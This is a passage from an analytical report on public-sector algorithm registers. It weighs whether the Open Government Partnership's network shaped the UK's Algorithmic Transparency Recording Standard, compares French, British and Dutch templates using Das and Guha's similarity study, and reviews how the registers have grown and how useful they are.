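The dates do not support this. The government published the standard on 29 November 2021. The deadline for submitting the plan to OGP was 31 December, and the plan came out on 31 January 2022, according to the UK government's *UK National Action Plan for Open Government 2021-2023 implementation self-assessment*. Natalia Domagala, an official who worked on the standard, described its contents in Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom* and noted that the government was still finalising the plan. The commitment's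 text treats the standard as a separate project already under way, and work on the commitment's first milestone was not due to start until March 2022.

Other organisations can also claim some credit for the standard. The trade publication Research Live, in *UK government publishes new standard for algorithmic transparency*, linked the launch to the National AI Strategy and the National Data Strategy. It also cited a recommendation from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, that public bodies should have a mandatory duty of transparency. *Government introduces first draft algorithmic transparency standard*, from the policy organisation Policy Connect, calls the standard a key recommendation of two reports by the organisation and a cross-party group in Parliament.

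The competition for credit is understandable, since the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the standard as "internationally renowned as best practice". OGP's case study acknowledges that even the decision to make it mandatory for central government came through the response to a consultation on the 2023 AI white paper.

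A weaker version of OGP's claim may be true. The data ethics group was discussing algorithmic transparency in 2021, while officials were designing the standard, so its members may have influenced the design. The government also published the first completed records in June 2022, while the plan was in effect. Civil society put summaries of all the working groups' meetings online, and comparing them with early drafts of the standard could show whether the group influenced it.

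### Newer commitments

Scotland has promised something similar to the ATRS in its own action plan, according to the Open Government Partnership. Scottish officials belong to the network, but they also deal with the UK government in many other ways, so the similarity is weak evidence of where they got the idea.

The Netherlands may offer a better test. In February 2026, Open Government Partnership reported that the country's updated plan had three new commitments under the heading "Open Algorithms", and that the government was using the plan to develop ways for citizens to give feedback on algorithms. The Dutch had already used that heading in 2018, so it is not evidence of the network's influence. But at that month's webinar, where a Dutch official also spoke, Marlena Wisniak of ECNL recommended that such feedback channels give priority to high-impact systems, particularly in law enforcement,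 border control and national security. If the Dutch channels cover those areas first, and earlier drafts did not, the network could reasonably claim to have influenced the plan.

Spain shows that governments also make such commitments without visible help from the network. It has promised inclusive digital rights where public bodies use AI, and this work includes the narrowly limited drafting tool that its justice ministry presented in October 2026. Spain may be an unlisted member, but the simpler explanation is that OGP invited a speaker from Spain because the country already had work to present, much as it had brought together France, the Netherlands and New Zealand in 2020.

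### Peer learning without promises

OGP could fairly reply that the network offers peer learning and was never meant to produce commitments. Some of its benefits would not appear in an action plan. For example, an official might learn from a colleague abroad that a proposed register was unworkable and persuade a minister to drop it, and the IRM would have nothing to assess. Domagala praised the network for its help during work on the standard, not for the British commitment.

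This is a good reason not to call the network a failure just because few commitments mention it. Whether it shaped commitments is still an open question because, according to OGP's membership page, many members are carrying out reforms through their action plans, and others join partly for their potential to make commitments later. The second group will be more informative, since a government that had no commitment on algorithms when its officials joined cannot have been recruited because of one.

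The 2026 rules should make such cases easier to judge, because a single commitment could now follow within months of the conversation that prompted it. OGP could also ask governments to state in each new commitment what they learned from other members and what they changed as a result. The IRM could then ask the officials who drafted it the same questions.

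## Whether members' registers and standards grew alike

If the network influenced what governments publish about algorithms, its members should have come to ask for similar information in their templates. France and the United Kingdom are the best pair to compare because officials from both attended the November 2020 meeting, and each government released its first template within about a year of it.

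### How France wrote its guidance

Many French agencies struggled to meet their legal duty to list algorithms, partly because they had no guidance on how to find them or what to say about them. According to Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*, Etalab formed a working group in the summer of 2020 with volunteers from the education ministry, the customs department and the cities of Antibes and Lyon. Some were only exploring the idea of a register, while others had almost finished one. They compared progress until December, and Etalab released the first version of its guidance in February 2021.

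The guidance covers four categories of information about each algorithm: the agency responsible, the context and the algorithm's place in the decision-making process, the impact of the decision, and the technical workings. Etalab tried to balance openness against what agencies had the resources to supply. It also wanted the entries to be detailed enough for officials to use when answering citizens' requests for information.

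One official in the group found that the hardest part was getting agencies to recognise their own algorithms. In a 2021 paper by Natalia Domagala of the UK Cabinet Office and Soizic Pénicaud and Simon Chignard of Etalab, the official recalls that many agencies said they had no algorithms because they had no "super-machines". The official then asked instead whether they had procedures systematic enough to turn data into a result that informed a decision. The group advised others to list an agency's everyday decisions first and work back to any algorithmic steps. Lyon started with its social affairs departments, whose decisions affect vulnerable people. Antibes used the guidance to publish an inventory of seven algorithms.

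### How the United Kingdom wrote its standard

The Central Digital and Data Office, the Cabinet Office unit behind the ATRS, first asked experts from civil society and universities what they wanted to see published. It then asked colleagues across government how much of that information they already collected. Domagala, who worked there, described the process in a post for the Open Government Partnership.

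The team also wanted to hear from the public, but surveys had found that few people knew much about the subject. It therefore worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the research firm BritainThinks to recruit 36 people from across the country and spend more than five hours with them over three weeks. The participants learned about the subject as they discussed algorithms in policing, parking and recruitment, and then designed their own prototypes.

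The exercise led to a recommendation, which the team adopted, to split the information into two tiers. Tier one is a short explanation of how and why an agency uses a tool and how to find out more. Tier two has five categories of information for people who want the details, such as journalists and academics.

| Information | France, February 2021 | United Kingdom, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for non-experts | No separate category | Tier one |
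| Who is responsible | The agency responsible | Tier two: owner and responsibility, including suppliers |
| Role in the decision | Context and place in the decision-making process | Tier two: the decision and human oversight |
| Effect of the decision | Impact of the decision | No separate category |
| How it works | Technical workings | Tier two: description of the tool |
| Data | No separate category | Tier two: data used to train and run the tool |
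| Risks | No separate category | Tier two: risks, mitigations and impact assessments |

Both templates cover responsibility, the algorithm's role in the decision and how it works. Most officials describing an algorithm would probably include responsibility and how it works without consulting another country. The match on the algorithm's role in the decision is more interesting because a purely technical template could leave it out. But the French legal framework already treated algorithms as part of a wider process involving people before the network first met, so British officials could have got the idea by reading about France.

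The differences are at least as large. The French guidance has no counterpart to the British tiers, which came out of the public exercise. It also has no separate categories for data or risks, although an agency could presumably cover data under technical workings.

The Dutch national standard is different again. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that it has sections on general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata, but no dedicated field for training data. Peer networks can evidently produce a common template if they set out to, as Eurocities, a network of European cities, did with nine of its members. According to the same paper, the Eurocities standard requires a separate entry on training data, though cities take part voluntarily.

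### What the officials said about each other

British officials knew about the French work. The Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), published the day the ATRS came out, cited French and Dutch guidance, the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, and a report by New York City as earlier examples.

Domagala was a member of the network throughout the standard's development and called the chance to talk to colleagues abroad "invaluable". The acknowledgements in the paper with the Etalab officials also include the network's members. According to the paper, no global standard for algorithmic transparency existed, and OGP's group had been discussing how governments might reconcile their approaches.

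This is good evidence that the people writing these templates talked to each other, and that at least one of them found it useful. It doesn't show what they changed as a result. Domagala doesn't name any field that came from another member, and says the standard was based directly on the work with experts, officials and the public.

The timing also provides little evidence that the network prompted Britain to act. The British government had promised to look into transparency mechanisms in its National Data Strategy of September 2020, two months before the first network meeting at which OGP recorded a British participant. The network could still have affected the design.

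A later British account suggests that officials hoped for convergence. In *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an entry in OECD OPSI's international database of public-sector innovations, the British team reported that the standard had featured in the network. The team also said it had contacted officials from several governments about "aligning our policies". The entry does not name these governments or report any agreement with them.

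### Measuring similarity across countries

Das and Guha (2026) made the only large statistical comparison, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They identified national sources in 17 countries but excluded those of Australia, China and India because they could not obtain the full data. They compared the other 14 countries' sources with two international collections. The 8,368 records they gathered cover 72 countries and include some systems twice.

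Because registers use different names for the same information, Das and Guha mapped the columns to 23 common fields, such as legal basis, human involvement and risk. They then compared each pair of templates using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of fields that appear in both templates by the number that appear in at least one. Scores range from 0, for templates with no fields in common, to 1, for templates with the same fields. For example, if one register has fields for a system's name, organisation, description and legal basis, and another has fields for the name, organisation, description and risks, they share three of five fields and score 0.6.

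The 16 sources make 120 pairs, whose scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 and averaged 0.53. Two registers with ten fields each would score about 0.53 if they shared seven. A difference in length also lowers the score. Argentina's register has only five of the 23 fields and the American inventory has 21, so the two could score at most 0.24, even if the American inventory included all five of Argentina's fields.

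Das and Guha next tested whether registers adopted at around the same time were more alike, as they might be if governments were copying a current model. The 82 pairs adopted within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the 38 pairs further apart averaged 0.504. The difference was not statistically significant. In a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the adoption years among the registers and recalculates the gap, a gap at least as large appeared about 18% of the time (p = 0.184). They also grouped similar templates together and found no clear regional patterns.

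This is weak evidence against the network's influence, because Das and Guha never tested for it. They note that belonging to the same networks may make templates converge, but they did not record who belonged to OGP's. With only 16 sources, they could also easily have missed a modest effect. Seven of their countries have appeared on OGP's lists of participants: Canada, Chile, Colombia, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. A researcher could compare the average score of the 21 pairs these countries form with that of the other 99 pairs, shuffling membership instead of dates to test the difference. Even then, a high score among members would not show that the network caused it.

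The results show a few similarities between members. Chile and Colombia have the most similar templates, at 0.85. However, both countries first appear on OGP's 2026 list, and as Spanish-speaking countries in the same region they have many other ways to learn from each other. The next most similar templates, at 0.83, are those of Mexico and Public Sector Tech Watch, one of the international collections.

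Only France and the Netherlands ask for the legal basis of each system. One might have taken the idea from the other, since both took part in the network's first exchange, but European data protection law also gives each government an independent reason to ask, because it requires public bodies to have a legal basis for processing personal data.

France and the United Kingdom also list very similar mixes of pilots, working systems and retired systems. They score 0.025 on a measure that runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no overlap. Chile and Colombia score 0.711, largely because Colombia classifies about two-thirds of its systems as still in development. The measure compares the contents of the registers, which can differ a great deal even when the templates match.

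Das and Guha found fields for risks only in the Dutch and American registers, which looks wrong for the United Kingdom because the second tier of the ATRS includes questions about risks. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) studied the British register in more detail in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, and describe entries that cover impact assessments and the steps taken to reduce risk. Das and Guha may have worked from an abridged dataset rather than the full records. Correcting this would make the British template look more like the Dutch one and less like the French one. Das and Guha also do not name their source for France's 120 records, which may not follow Etalab's guidance.

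### Templates that travelled by other routes

Das and Guha list direct borrowing of a template as one kind of evidence that a policy has spread, and Estonia clearly borrowed one from the UK, another member of the network. Estonia's government translated the ATRS and piloted it under the UK–Estonia Tech Partnership, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Estonian officials had attended a network meeting around late 2022 and may have heard of the standard there, but the article credits the bilateral partnership and doesn't mention OGP. It gives no results from the pilot, so it is unclear whether Estonia kept the template.

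The same article describes another channel, review by international experts. The British government worked with a Montreal research centre to arrange such a review of the ATRS after a 2024 project on algorithmic transparency by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The government was considering the experts' recommendations for a future update.

Scotland's register runs on the same technical platform as the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers and has no schema of its own, as Peljto and colleagues point out. Similarities between the Scottish and Helsinki entries may therefore come more from the shared software than from communication between officials.

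### How large the registers have become

Registers of any kind are still unusual. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18% of 135 countries required the disclosure of government AI systems. The Dutch and British registers both started small and have grown quickly.

| Period | Dutch register | British register |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 109 | 6 |
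| Mid-2025 | 1,034 | Over 70 |
| Early 2026 | Over 1,300 | 125 |
| Summer 2026 | 1,507 | 133 |

The Dutch register, the Algoritmeregister, opened in December 2022 with entries from 14 organisations. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 502 organisations for February 2026, while the Open Government Partnership reported 326. The dashboard figure is higher because it includes affiliated organisations that have not yet published anything. By 5 June there were 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 published descriptions. The summer figures in the table are Das and Guha's counts.

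These totals are a poor measure of how complete the register is. Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (December 2024) estimated that the register contained only 2% of the government algorithms with a significant impact. That figure is rough because nobody has a full count of those algorithms, and the register has grown since. The report also found that ministries had supplied only 4% of the entries. Registration is voluntary, and the Dutch government said in a letter to parliament that it did not yet think the time was right to make it a legal duty.

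The British standard was also voluntary at first, and a 2022 pilot with more than ten teams produced six published records. The UK government made it mandatory for departments on 6 February 2024. Officials found that departments did not start submitting records just because ministers had agreed to the rule, and the register had only 59 when the Open Government Partnership wrote its case study. The UK government's *Working in the open* put the number at over 70 in May 2025. Departments then met a target to publish records for every tool they had identified as in scope in March 2025 by the end of that year.

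The British register is smaller partly because it covers fewer bodies. Local councils supply many of the Dutch entries, but most British councils have no duty to use the ATRS. What counts as an entry also varies a lot. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a mortgage repayment calculator alongside tools that assess the risk of reoffending and look for fraud in requests for benefit advances.

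### Whether people can use the information

The British public exercise found that people might not read the records themselves but would be reassured if experts could examine them on their behalf. But Dutch research that Peljto and colleagues review suggests that such records don't serve experts very well. Esther Nieuwenhuizen found in 2024 that oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs considered the Dutch register's information of limited use. Only 5% of its entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

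*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a small study of one Dutch city, gives a better idea of what is missing. In it, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people (municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups) to map the workings of a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool's register entry was fairly detailed by most standards, covering the data, the caseworkers' discretion, the relevant laws and the complaints procedure.

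Even so, the participants' contributions revealed hazards that the researchers could not have identified from the entry alone, including wrongly denied benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance and people being unable to contest a bad decision. Eight people and one tool are too few to judge registers in general, and the study did not include benefit claimants. But it suggests that adding fields to a template would only partly solve the problem, because people who deal with the consequences have some of the relevant knowledge.

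The evidence that registers help the agencies themselves is somewhat stronger. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. According to OECD OPSI, teams in the British pilot reported a similar benefit, but they had chosen to take part, and the British government was describing its own project.
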